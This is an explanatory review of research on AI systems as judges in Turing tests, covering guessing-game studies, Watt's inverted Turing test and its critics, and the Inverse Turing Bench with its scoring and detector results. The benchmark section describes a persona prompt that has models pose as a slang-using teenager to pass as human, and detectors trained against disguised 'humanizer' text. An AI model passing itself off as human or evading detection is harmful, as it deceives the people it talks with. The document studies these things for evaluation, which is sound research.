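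In one game, each player chooses a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and choose 33, the best guess is 22. If everybody keeps reasoning this way indefinitely, the answer is 0, the game's equilibrium. A good guess therefore depends on how far you expect the others to reason.

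In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave this game to 28 models. Each played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". The table shows the median guesses of five of them.

| Model | Humans | Other AI models | "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
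| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classed 21 of the 28 models as adjusting consistently to their opponents. Among those models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI systems.

These models clearly treat humans and AI systems differently, but their model of AI systems is not very accurate. If all 28 models played a single game using their median guesses against other AIs, the average guess would be 7.8 and the target would be 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would lose. Those 13 seem to have assumed that every AI reasons perfectly, which is not true of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

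Kim interprets the results as a form of self-awareness, because most models guessed lowest against opponents like themselves. That part of the effect is small, about one point on average, and Kim acknowledges that the wording of the prompt may influence it. A model could also have learned the common idea that computers are more logical than people without being self-aware.

Models also distinguish between kinds of people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of five models in each of 16 versions of the game. In one comparison, the opponents had either high or low scores on a test of cognitive reflection. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8 on average against high scorers and 28 against low scorers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 and 25. These models seem to be using a dimension of Mind-space. Whether a model makes this distinction also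 seems to depend on its size. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters guessed about 44 against either group, while one with 405 billion guessed 10 and 32.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models mostly treat their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. Against undergraduates, the five models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, while real students in the original 1995 experiment averaged 36.7. A lower guess isn't necessarily worse, because the winning number against those students is about 24. The two GPT models, at around 22, would have done well, but Llama 4 Maverick, at 2.8, would not. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so it's hard to tell whether a model was predicting students or playing the part of one.

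People have similar expectations. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), participants played a number-choosing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. They chose significantly lower numbers when the other two players were ChatGPT and Claude than when they were humans.

There is a real difference between people and language models for both sides to learn. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare the two in strategic games, all of which report a measurable difference. In one of the studies, models did well in games of self-interest but worse than people in a game that required coordination, so greater rationality alone does not explain the difference.

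### How rational models expect people to be

A judge also needs an accurate idea of human behaviour, and language models tend to idealise it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would take, using 9,831 problems that real people had already answered. For example, one option might be $5 for certain and the other a 50% chance of $10.

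When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option, and they correlated only moderately with GPT-4o's predictions, at 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

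GPT-4o did much better on the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. If a person takes one sweet when they could have had two others, they probably like that one a lot. Liu and colleagues used 47 such choices, which people had already ranked by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97.

This is the same kind of reasoning as the judge's. One starts with a rule for how people choose, then uses Bayes' theorem to work back from the choice to the preference:

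P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

People apply this rule as if others chose rationally, though they often don't choose rationally themselves. GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs because it relied on the same assumption. Its view of people was closer to what people believe about one another than to how they behave. In a Turing test, machines that fool people may well also fool a model that shares people's idea of a human.

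The models in this study date from 2024, but later work found similar results, with one exception. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared language models with participants in operations management experiments and found the models more rational on average. The exception was a forecasting task, in which people reacted too strongly to new figures when demand was stable and slightly too weakly when it was unstable. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the ideal when demand was stable but further from it when demand was unstable.

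### Recognising other models

In all these experiments, the prompt identifies the other party and the model has to predict what they will do. A judge has to do the reverse and infer the kind of speaker from the replies. A language model might have an advantage with AI witnesses, because it could use itself as a guide. Conway and colleagues suggest that a person's own mind is a good model of similar minds, provided the person understands their own mind accurately.

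In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify one another, an ability they call interlocutor awareness. A model read a single reply, such as a solution to a maths problem, a summary or an answer to a moral question, and chose from a list which model family had written it. The replies came from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models. The experiment included no human replies, so it covers only differences among AI systems.

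Models were best at recognising replies from their own family. Many identified more than 90% of them, but a model that always answers "GPT" would also identify every GPT reply. Choi and colleagues therefore mainly report the F1 score, which also penalises a model for naming a family wrongly. On the maths problems, the GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for their own family. Always answering "GPT" would score 0.33 if the five families were equally common. At least on this task, apparent self-recognition may be largely a habit of naming one's own family. A forced choice between two transcripts removes most of this problem, because the judge cannot give the same answer to both.

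There is better evidence that models can use a partner's identity once they know it. Choi and colleagues had one model explain maths problems to another, which then tried to solve them. When the explaining model knew the solver's name, weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B improved by up to 10%, and the explanations they received were more structured. Strong solvers hardly benefited. These results are consistent with the explaining models having some idea of their partners' limits. However, models also gained more from the explanations of closely related models, which could simply mean that related models phrase things similarly.

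Models correctly named their partner's model family 33.8% of the time when the partner was released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models having seen older models' output during training. A judge that depends on this familiarity will have the most trouble with AI witnesses newer than itself.

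## The inverted Turing test: the argument and its critics

Thirty years before Hager and colleagues published their benchmark, Stuart Watt proposed making a machine the judge in a Turing test. His article, *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), is as much about human judges as about machines. Watt thought that the result of a Turing test depends heavily on how readily people see minds, and he wanted a version that would examine this readiness directly.

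### Watt's argument

The argument starts from the claim that humans have a natural faculty for understanding and predicting one another, which evolved because they live in complex societies. Watt calls this faculty naive psychology. Another of Watt's papers, *The Naive Psychology Manifesto*, describes it as the ability to see one another "as minds rather than as bodies". It overlaps with theory of mind, but Watt is especially interested in an earlier step, deciding whether something has a mind at all. People do this quickly and mostly without deliberation, partly by checking how similar the thing is to themselves. Watt admits that similarity is a poor logical argument for the existence of another mind, and claims only that people judge this way.

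Watt then argues that every Turing test relies on this faculty in the judge. The witness's behaviour probably matters most, but people also respond to things like appearance and familiarity. Turing had the witness reply by teleprinter so that looks would not count. Watt objects that people mostly used such devices with unintelligent machines, so the teleprinter itself could lead judges to expect one. The same conversation by telephone might end in a different verdict. Judges can also mistake a machine for a human, like the interrogator in Jones and Bergen's study who took ELIZA's rudeness for a human trait.

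The witness may need naive psychology as well, but the standard test is a poor way to find out. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass without understanding anyone, by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Watt replies that nobody could build so large a table, and that any real machine would at least have to respond to people's feelings and beliefs as if it understood them. An interrogator could try to check this with a false-belief story, but Watt doubts that the story of Sally and Anne would work the same way in a text chat, where there are no puppets and Sally is hypothetical. Whatever the interrogator asks, a human who sees minds almost everywhere still has to evaluate the answer.

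Watt therefore makes the machine the judge. If it attributes minds only where people do, and everywhere they do, that is evidence that it has the faculty, and the evidence no longer depends on a generous human judge. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from matching judgments to a shared faculty, which Robert French, a cognitive scientist, attacked in the same year.

### What counts as a pass

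Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000) quote Watt's criterion in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, a review of the whole debate. The criterion covers three kinds of pair.

| Witnesses | Human judges | A machine that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Cannot tell them apart | Cannot tell them apart |
| A human and a machine that passes the normal Turing test | Cannot tell them apart | Cannot tell them apart |
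| A human and a machine that fails the normal Turing test | Can tell them apart | Can tell them apart |

Watt sums this up by saying that the machine's powers of discrimination should be equivalent to a human's. A judge therefore passes by matching human judgment. A perfect detector would fail in the second row because it would separate witnesses that people cannot. An accuracy score, such as GPTZero's on Hager and colleagues' benchmark, instead goes up whenever the judge is right, including where people are wrong.

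Jones and Bergen's results include a case that Watt's wording does not cover. Their interrogators were right in 77% of games against ELIZA but in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. The second figure is well below chance, so they did tell the two witnesses apart, but they usually judged GPT-4.5 to be the human. If "unable to distinguish" means guessing, a machine that passes would be right about GPT-4.5 in half of games, nearly twice as often as people are. If its powers have to be equivalent to a human's, it should make the same mistake as people in about 73% of games. This second reading fits Watt's purpose better, since a machine that makes people's mistakes is more likely to share their idea of what a human is like.

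Equal accuracy also does not establish a match, because two judges can be right equally often about different games. If each is right in 77% of the ELIZA games and their errors are independent, they agree in only 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²). A strict version of Watt's test would compare verdicts game by game. It would also need several people to judge each conversation, because a machine can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

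According to Saygin and colleagues, Watt meant the test as a thought experiment, not a goal for AI research. Even a pass would be only inductive evidence about the machine's mind. Later researchers have nevertheless run versions of it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports one of them and, like Watt, treats the test as a measure of naive psychology.

### Objections that Watt anticipated

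One worry is that a machine could fake the result by tossing a coin, since it would then fail to tell witnesses apart. Watt rightly replies that a coin-tosser would also fail to separate humans from weak machines. Watt also argues that separating them as well as a person does requires the same background knowledge and skills as passing the normal Turing test. This was plausible in 1996 but is hard to maintain now that statistical detectors can recognise much machine-written text without such knowledge.

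A machine might also have special access to witnesses like itself. Watt compares this with a standard test in which the interrogator and the human witness are separated identical twins. The interrogator could ask about eye colour but would learn nothing about intelligence from the answer. Watt proposes choosing participants to prevent this. With language models, researchers can leave out pairs in which the judge and the AI witness are the same model. Choi and colleagues' results on self-recognition suggest that the advantage may be small in any case.

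The test also looks circular, because it defines a kind of mind partly by the ability to recognise that kind of mind. Watt accepts that it is recursive but denies that this leads to an infinite regress, because the participants take turns guessing each other's thoughts, as people do in any conversation, and each turn builds on the last. This reply seems right, and the problem is smaller still when the judge only reads a finished transcript and the witness never has to guess what the judge is thinking.

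A more serious objection is that the inverted test is redundant. Selmer Bringsjord, in a reply to Watt summarised by Saygin and colleagues, calls it "provably redundant" because the standard test already entails it. An interrogator could, for example, show the witness two transcripts and ask which came from a machine. If the witness judged them very differently from how a person would, the interrogator could tell it was a machine. Watt accepts this for a test with no time limit and a properly critical interrogator, but doubts that people can be critical enough, because they so readily attribute minds to things.

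Jones and Bergen's games support Watt on this. Small talk was common in them, and a witness can get through small talk without judging anyone else. So Bringsjord is right that the standard test could include judging others, but in practice it rarely does. Even if it did, the interrogator's verdict would combine the witness's skill at judging with its typing, manners and everything else.

Bringsjord also believes that naive psychology is fading in many people, himself included, and will soon disappear as programs become hard to tell from humans in writing. Some programs have now reached that point, but people still readily take them for human, as the votes for GPT-4.5 show.

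### A smaller test, or none at all

Collins (1997), in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, argues that all the problems of AI come down to one deep problem, which is how to make a computer that learns from its surroundings, including its social surroundings, as people do. The problem shows up as "interpretative asymmetry", meaning that people skilfully repair faulty speech and writing, including a machine's, but machines cannot do the same for people. The inverted test would require the machine to do some of this repair, which Watt had counted as an advantage. Collins considers the inversion an unnecessary complication and proposes an editing test, in which people and machines correct short passages of bad English. If the machine's corrections are indistinguishable from a person's, the deep problem has been solved.

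Language models now routinely correct faulty English, but they learned to do so largely from an enormous body of text, whereas people learn from those around them. Collins's test therefore seems passable in a way he did not have in mind, which makes it a poor replacement for Watt's test. Watt's test has the same weakness, because both involve inferring how a machine works from its output's resemblance to a person's.

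Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes reject all imitation games. In Saygin and colleagues' account, they grant that Watt has a point about naive psychology, but add that Turing's original game between a man and a woman is immune to most of it, because its interrogator is not thinking about the differences between humans and machines. They mainly object to imitation as an aim. Artificial flight did not have to copy natural flight to be useful, and they think AI should likewise produce things useful to people, whether or not those things work as people do. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, came to a similar view and asked whether anyone really needs computers that make spelling mistakes.

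This argument is mostly about what to build, and it is a weak objection to using the test to measure an ability. Watt never proposed that engineers should aim to pass the test. But the argument is a good reason not to treat Watt's criterion as a standard of quality, since a judge that reproduces people's errors is worse at identifying the human than one that avoids them.

### French's mindless program

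French's objection grew out of an earlier argument about the standard test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but disagreed that anyone would soon build one. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight devised on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. An object passes if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes and bats would fail, so the islanders have devised a test for flying like a seagull. French thinks the Turing test likewise tests for human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

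French relies on what he calls subcognitive questions to separate humans from machines. The answers come from unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime of living in a human body and a particular culture. For example, most people would agree that the made-up word "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a computer company and quite a good one for air-filled bags tied to your feet to cross a swamp. They can also rate dry leaves as hiding places, even if nobody has asked them to before.

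*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) describes how an interrogator would use such questions. Before the test, she writes a long list of them and gives it to a large random sample of people from the same population as the human witness. The distribution of their answers is the human subcognitive profile. During the test, she asks both witnesses the same questions, and the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile is the human.

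French does not specify a measure of closeness. A simple one would be to take the difference between a witness's rating and the average human rating for each question, square it, and add up the results:

D = Σ (witness's rating − average human rating)²

The witness with the lower D is judged human. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 10 (excellent).

| Question | Human average | Witness A | Witness B |
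|---|---|---|---|
| Flugblogs as the name of a computer company | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Flugblogs as the name of bags for crossing swamps | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Dry leaves as hiding places | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| D | | 2 | 61 |

The interrogator judges Witness A human by a wide margin, using only a list and some arithmetic, and needs no insight into either witness. In his reply to Watt, French therefore replaces the interrogator with a computer that stores the questions and the profile, runs a small statistics routine, and separates humans from machines without understanding anything. If such a program can pass the inverted test, passing does not show naive psychology.

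Whether the program would pass depends on which human judges set the standard. If they all use French's list, the program makes the same calculation as they do and matches them exactly, including on any machine good enough to fit the profile. Ordinary interrogators have no such list, and the program might well be too accurate to match them, because it could identify machines that they take for human. Watt's demand for a match with human judgment gives only a little protection against French's program, because somebody could train another program to predict ordinary people's verdicts from the features of past conversations. That program could come close to matching them without any more understanding than the first.

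In Watt's defence, the program's knowledge of people comes from the survey, so it would have nothing to compare in a conversation that included none of the listed questions. A judge with naive psychology should cope much better with such a conversation. This suggests a harder version of the inverted test, with situations that no survey has covered, but the objection still applies to the version Watt proposed.

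### Can a machine learn the answers from text?

French's program works only if machines give different answers from people. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that their answers need not differ. Turney agreed with French that the Turing test is too strong, but disagreed that a computer needs a body to answer French's questions. Turney's program, PMI-IR, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appear near each other. It had already correctly answered 74% of the synonym questions from an English test on which foreign applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5%.

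One of French's made-up words was "Flugly", which he considered an awful name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, a good one for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and a perfect one for a teddy bear. Turney looked for names with a similar spelling by searching for words that begin with "Flu". For the actress, the score was

score = (pages with "glamorous" and "actress" near a "Flu" word) ÷ (pages with "glamorous" and "actress")

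He then rescaled the three scores to run from 1 to 10. He allowed himself only one attempt per question, to avoid adjusting the method until the answers looked right.

| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All relevant pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

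The order matches French's. The program also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better than banana peels. Turney reports that an informal survey found these answers humanlike.

Some of the ratings rest on very little evidence. The only page that linked a glamorous actress to a "Flu" word was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Newly cut grass got 10 out of 10 for its smell because of a single page. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got 5, the default when the search found nothing.

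French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried PMI-IR on new questions. They asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, including sharks, telephones and slimeballs. The students gave "slimeballs" one of the highest ratings, but PMI-IR gave it the lowest, at 1.06, slightly below "kangaroos" at 1.17. PMI-IR also rated 20 first names for a father and for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and John scored highest in both. "Father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same texts, and PMI-IR had no way to represent that mothers are women.

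These failures are decisive against PMI-IR, but they don't show that text can never supply the answers. Modern language models also learn from text, and they easily recognise that John is an unlikely name for a mother. By 2012 French himself had softened his position, accepting that vast records of people's lives could let computers answer questions about emotions and reactions that had recently seemed out of reach. He still expected questions about the body to reveal that they were machines. In his favourite example, you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and then try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers, but the ring fingers won't move apart. French published the answer along with the question, so a language model may have read it, but he could reply that there are thousands of similar questions whose answers nobody has written down.

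French and Labiouse also make an argument that does not depend on PMI-IR's poor performance. A well-prepared interrogator could try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it gets wrong. As long as any remained, she could unmask it. This works if she has access to the machine, or to one like it, and she would have to repeat the process for each new model. French's idea of a rigorous test is far from the games that language models have passed. In 2012 he was convinced that no machine would pass a Turing test in the foreseeable future. Jones and Bergen's models have since done so, but against students and paid participants, not interrogators using a subcognitive profile.

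A judge who only reads transcripts can't use French's method, because it depends on asking the right questions, and questions like his about Flugblogs rarely come up in a five-minute chat. But a program can compare a transcript with a statistical profile of how people and machines write, and reach a verdict without representing what either witness believed or wanted. Detectors such as GPTZero work in broadly this way, and GPTZero outscores the language models on Hager and colleagues' benchmark.

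## Inverse Turing Bench: construction, scoring and results

Hager and colleagues held no new conversations for their benchmark but reused transcripts from the three-party study.

### From 1,023 games to 557 pairs

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of that study, breaks its 1,023 games down by AI witness. Hager and colleagues kept only the 557 games with a length of 50 or more, so that the judge would have enough conversation to assess. The unit is presumably words, since the median game had eight messages.

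| AI witness | Original games | Pairs in the benchmark | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 247 | 136 | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 135 | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | 80 | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 123 | 75 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 70 | 12.6% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 61 | 11.0% |

The filter removed more than half of the ELIZA games but only about a third of those with GPT-4o. Human interrogators did about as well on the remaining games (54.6% correct) as on the full set (53.2%).

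Nearly half of the AI witnesses in the benchmark had the persona prompt. This share comes from the original experiment, in which each interrogator met one witness from each of four groups, two of which consisted entirely of persona-prompted models. It is not an estimate of how often AI systems pose as people elsewhere, and a different share would have produced very different scores.

Under the persona prompt, the model must play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It must never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe for missing letters. Most of its replies should be shorter than five words, and it should use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), though not constantly.

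### A sample pair

Hager and colleagues print one pair as an example, without saying which witness is human. In both conversations, the interrogator begins by asking what the witness does in their free time. Witness A likes hiking and the beach, names two trails and a beach near San Diego, and orders a cheeseburger without tomato at In-N-Out. Witness B plays League and Overwatch, has not heard of the YouTubers the interrogator likes, and recommends a taco place in Chula Vista.

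Both witnesses know the area, so local knowledge doesn't show which one is the AI. Witness B probably is, because B mentions gaming, the hobby in the persona prompt, and uses "fr" and "ngl", the prompt's two example abbreviations. However, B also writes "haven't" and "what's" with apostrophes, which the prompt forbids. The judge has not seen the prompt, and both witnesses come across as young Californians with ordinary hobbies.

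### The judge's instructions

The prompt for the language models describes the task as an offline Turing test and instructs them to ignore the interrogator and focus on the witnesses. It adds that the AI is "highly advanced", so the differences may be very subtle. The models must reply with only "A" or "B", though those with a reasoning mode can think first.

The judge gets no examples and no information about the participants or personas, so it must rely on its own idea of how people and AI systems chat. The original interrogators had an advantage here, because students talked to other students and Prolific workers to other Prolific workers.

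The instruction to ignore the interrogator makes sense because the interrogator is human in both transcripts, but a judge who followed it literally would lose the questions, which are needed as context. The description of the AI as highly advanced is also wrong for ELIZA.

The correct answer is the position of the human witness, which is A in 274 pairs and B in 283. A judge that always answered "B" would score 50.8%.

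Anyone can enter a judge on the public leaderboard. According to roc-hci's *Turing Test Judge Benchmark*, the dataset's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each item has an ID number and two transcripts. Entrants run their own model on the transcripts with a script the team supplies, then submit the model's answers for scoring.

The download leaves out the correct labels, but Jones and Bergen had already put the anonymised transcripts of all their games online, so an entrant could look up the answers, and a new model might have been trained on them. Hager and colleagues plan to release more complex dialogues if developers use the benchmark to make their models harder to detect.

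### Checks for learnable patterns

A judge might succeed by noticing a few telltale words. To test how well this would work, Hager and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the labelled pairs. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part once, after training it on the other nine. The classifier is therefore never tested on pairs it was trained on.

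One classifier used TF-IDF, a way of weighting words by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are elsewhere. In its basic form, the weight is

weight = (uses of the word in this text) × ln(number of texts ÷ number of texts with the word)

The benchmark has 1,114 transcripts. A word that occurs in 500 of them gets a weight of 0.8 each time a witness uses it, while a word that occurs in five gets 5.4. With these weights, the classifier was right in 47.04% of pairs, which is no better than guessing.

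The persona prompt may be part of the reason. It can make slang a sign of an AI rather than a human, and the two tendencies could cancel out. The result also doesn't rule out other superficial cues. Many TF-IDF programs discard punctuation and capitalization, and Hager and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. If it did, it could not have detected that a witness never used full stops.

The other classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model that takes word order and context into account. It read the full dialogues and reached 78.46% accuracy, getting three more pairs correct than the best general language model without training on the task. So about 500 labelled pairs are enough to teach a small model patterns that separate the witnesses. Hager and colleagues conclude that the benchmark works for judges without such training but may be less effective for judges trained on its data.

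It is unclear how much of DistilBERT's score reflects general differences between people and AI. Participants played the witness in several games, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data unless the researchers kept each person's games together. DistilBERT might then have relied on some individuals' typing habits. Its input also included the interrogator's messages, which the TF-IDF classifier did not receive, so word order and context alone do not explain the gap between the two scores.

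### How precise the scores are

A judge's score is its accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which it picks the human. Even a judge that tosses a coin will rarely get exactly half of 557 pairs right. The typical size of such chance deviations is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 557, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, or about 12 pairs. The human interrogators' 54.58% is 2.2 standard errors above 50%, so they did only slightly better than guessing. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 50.4% to 58.7%. Each interrogator played several games, so the results are not fully independent and the interval is probably a little too narrow.

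Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.92%, plus or minus 3.4 points, which is far above chance. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 75.94%, is only 11 pairs. Because both models judged the same pairs, they should be compared with a paired test, which uses only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong.

For example, if the models differed on 21 pairs, Opus must have been right on 16 and GPT-5.5 on 5, a split that would be unlikely if they were equally good. If they differed on 101 pairs, the split would be 56 to 45, which could easily happen by chance. Hager and colleagues do not report how many pairs the models differed on, so the order of the top two language models remains uncertain.

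The published p-values test only whether a judge is better than chance, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was significantly worse. It scored 39.86%, nearly five standard errors below 50%. Its answers reflected a real difference between the witnesses, but it systematically labelled the AI as the human. Reversing all its answers would have given it 60.14%, the same score as Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning.

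### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge who assesses one transcript at a time may say "human" too readily, as in the two-party Turing test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, signal detection theory separates how cautiously someone sets their response criterion from how well they can tell two things apart.

Let H be the hit rate, the share of human witnesses that the judge accepts as human, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of AI witnesses that it accepts as human. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) are then

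d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose one judge labels 71% of humans and 29% of AIs as human, and another labels 95% of humans and 71% of AIs as human. Both have a d' of about 1.1, but with equal numbers of humans and AIs, the first judge is right 71% of the time and the second only 62%. The first judge's c is 0, while the second's is −1.1, which means it labels participants as human too readily.

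In the benchmark, the judge can't call both witnesses human, but it can still prefer one position over the other. Here H is the share of "A" answers when the human is in A, and F is the share of "A" answers when the human is in B. If the judge has no preference and is right in a proportion p of pairs, then H = p and F = 1 − p. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p),

z(H) − z(F) = 2z(p)

For Opus this is 1.54, but that figure is too high to serve as d' because the judge has two transcripts to compare. Suppose the judge gives each transcript a score for how human it seems, and that humans' scores are d' higher on average than AIs', with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The score for A minus the score for B is then d' on average when the human is in A and −d' when the human is in B. These averages are 2d' apart, while the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2. The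 separation is therefore 2d' ÷ √2, or √2 × d'. Setting this equal to 2z(p) gives the usual forced-choice formula:

d' = 2z(p) ÷ √2 = √2 × z(p)

| Judge | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.41% | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.92% | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.94% | 1.00 |
| Human interrogators | 54.58% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.86% | −0.36 |

These values assume that the judges have no preference for either position. A judge with the same sensitivity as Opus but a strong preference for A might be right in 90% of pairs when the human is in A and 60% when the human is in B, for an accuracy of 75%, which would make it look worse than Opus. Researchers could check for a position preference by presenting every pair in both orders. GPTZero scores each transcript separately, so the order doesn't affect its results.

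### How DetectGPT works and why it fails here

Hager and colleagues also tested two programs that detect machine-generated text. One is DetectGPT (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which needs no training on labelled examples. It is based on the idea that a language model tends to produce text to which it assigns a higher probability than to slight variations of that text. People have no reason to choose the wording a model rates most probable, so a small change to their text may raise or lower its probability.

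DetectGPT works as follows:

1. A second model replaces short stretches of the text with alternatives, producing many slightly different versions.
2. A scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of each version.
3. The program subtracts the versions' average from the original's log probability:

   gap = log p(original) − average of log p(versions)

Suppose a hypothetical text has a log probability of −40 and its rewritten versions average −46, a gap of 6. Another has a log probability of −55 and its versions average −56, a gap of 1. DetectGPT would pick the first text as the machine's. In the benchmark, it calculated this gap for both transcripts and labelled the one with the larger gap AI.

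Mitchell and colleagues reported that their detector achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. This is equivalent to telling the human text from the AI text in 95% of random pairs. The detector was right in only 46.32% of pairs on Hager and colleagues' chat transcripts.

There are three likely reasons. Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT was less accurate when the scoring model was not the one that wrote the text, and Hager and colleagues scored with OPT-125M, which is far smaller than GPT-4.5 or Llama 405B. Chat messages are also very short. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 15% of the words, two at a time, which would change only three places in the text of a witness who wrote 40 words. They also left open whether a clever prompt could hide a model's text from detectors, which is roughly what the persona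 prompt is meant to do.

The result provides little evidence about newer methods of this kind, because Hager and colleagues did not test *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) or *AdaDetectGPT* (2025). *Fast-DetectGPT* replaces the comparison of whole rewritten texts with a calculation based on conditional probabilities. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues argue that relying on log probabilities alone can be suboptimal.

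### How GPTZero works

GPTZero is reputed to measure two simple properties of a text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) names them as perplexity, or how random the text is, and burstiness, or how much its sentences differ from one another. Hager and colleagues likewise group GPTZero with DetectGPT as a model based on word probabilities.

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's own paper, describes a different kind of program, a deep neural network trained on millions of texts labelled as human or AI. For each document, the network estimates the probability that it is human, AI or a mixture of both. The company keeps the details of the architecture secret.

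Hager and colleagues contrast "statistical" detection by GPTZero with "semantic" detection by language models, which they say considers things like coherence and reasoning. But a neural network trained on whole texts can learn patterns of meaning as well as style, and a language model can base its verdict on missing apostrophes. The scores alone therefore don't show whether GPTZero or any other judge relied on meaning or style.

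GPTZero was right in 89.41% of pairs when given only the witnesses' messages, and in 86.18% when given the full dialogues. The drop is unsurprising because the interrogator's messages add human text to both sides of each pair.

GPTZero's training data makes this success more surprising. Adam and colleagues list roughly 28 million documents, most of them news and web articles. Only 32,000 are conversations, and all of those are labelled "AI", so the detector's training included no human conversations.

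Adam and colleagues also trained GPTZero on disguised AI texts, made for example by asking the model to avoid typical AI vocabulary, translating the text through several languages or using commercial "humanizer" services. In GPTZero's own tests, the detector recognised 93.5% of disguised texts, compared with 57.3% and 49.7% for two competitors. This training might help explain why the persona prompt doesn't fool it, though a persona in live chat is not quite the same as a disguised essay.

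GPTZero, however, was right in only 36 of the 61 ELIZA pairs (59.02%), which is not clearly better than guessing. Hager and colleagues conclude that it is more an LLM detector than an AI detector. Adam and colleagues admit that their program can have trouble with weaker language models such as GPT-2, and ELIZA is not a language model. A person wrote its sentence templates, so there is some reason to call its text human.

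If the ELIZA figure comes from the run that scored 89.41%, these 61 pairs account for 25 of GPTZero's 59 errors, and GPTZero was right on 93% of the other 496 pairs.

Hager and colleagues do not say which version of GPTZero they used. The company behind it complains on its *AI Detection* page that studies often treat detectors as if they never changed, although it keeps updating its own. Repeating the test could therefore give a different score.

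### Language models as judges

The language models' scores range from 40% to 78%. The table shows each model's accuracy with the least and the most reasoning that Hager and colleagues tested. Some models had only one setting.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.56% | 77.92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.87% | 75.94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.45% | 68.22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.02% | 67.68% |
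| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.20% | 58.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57.99% | 60.14% |
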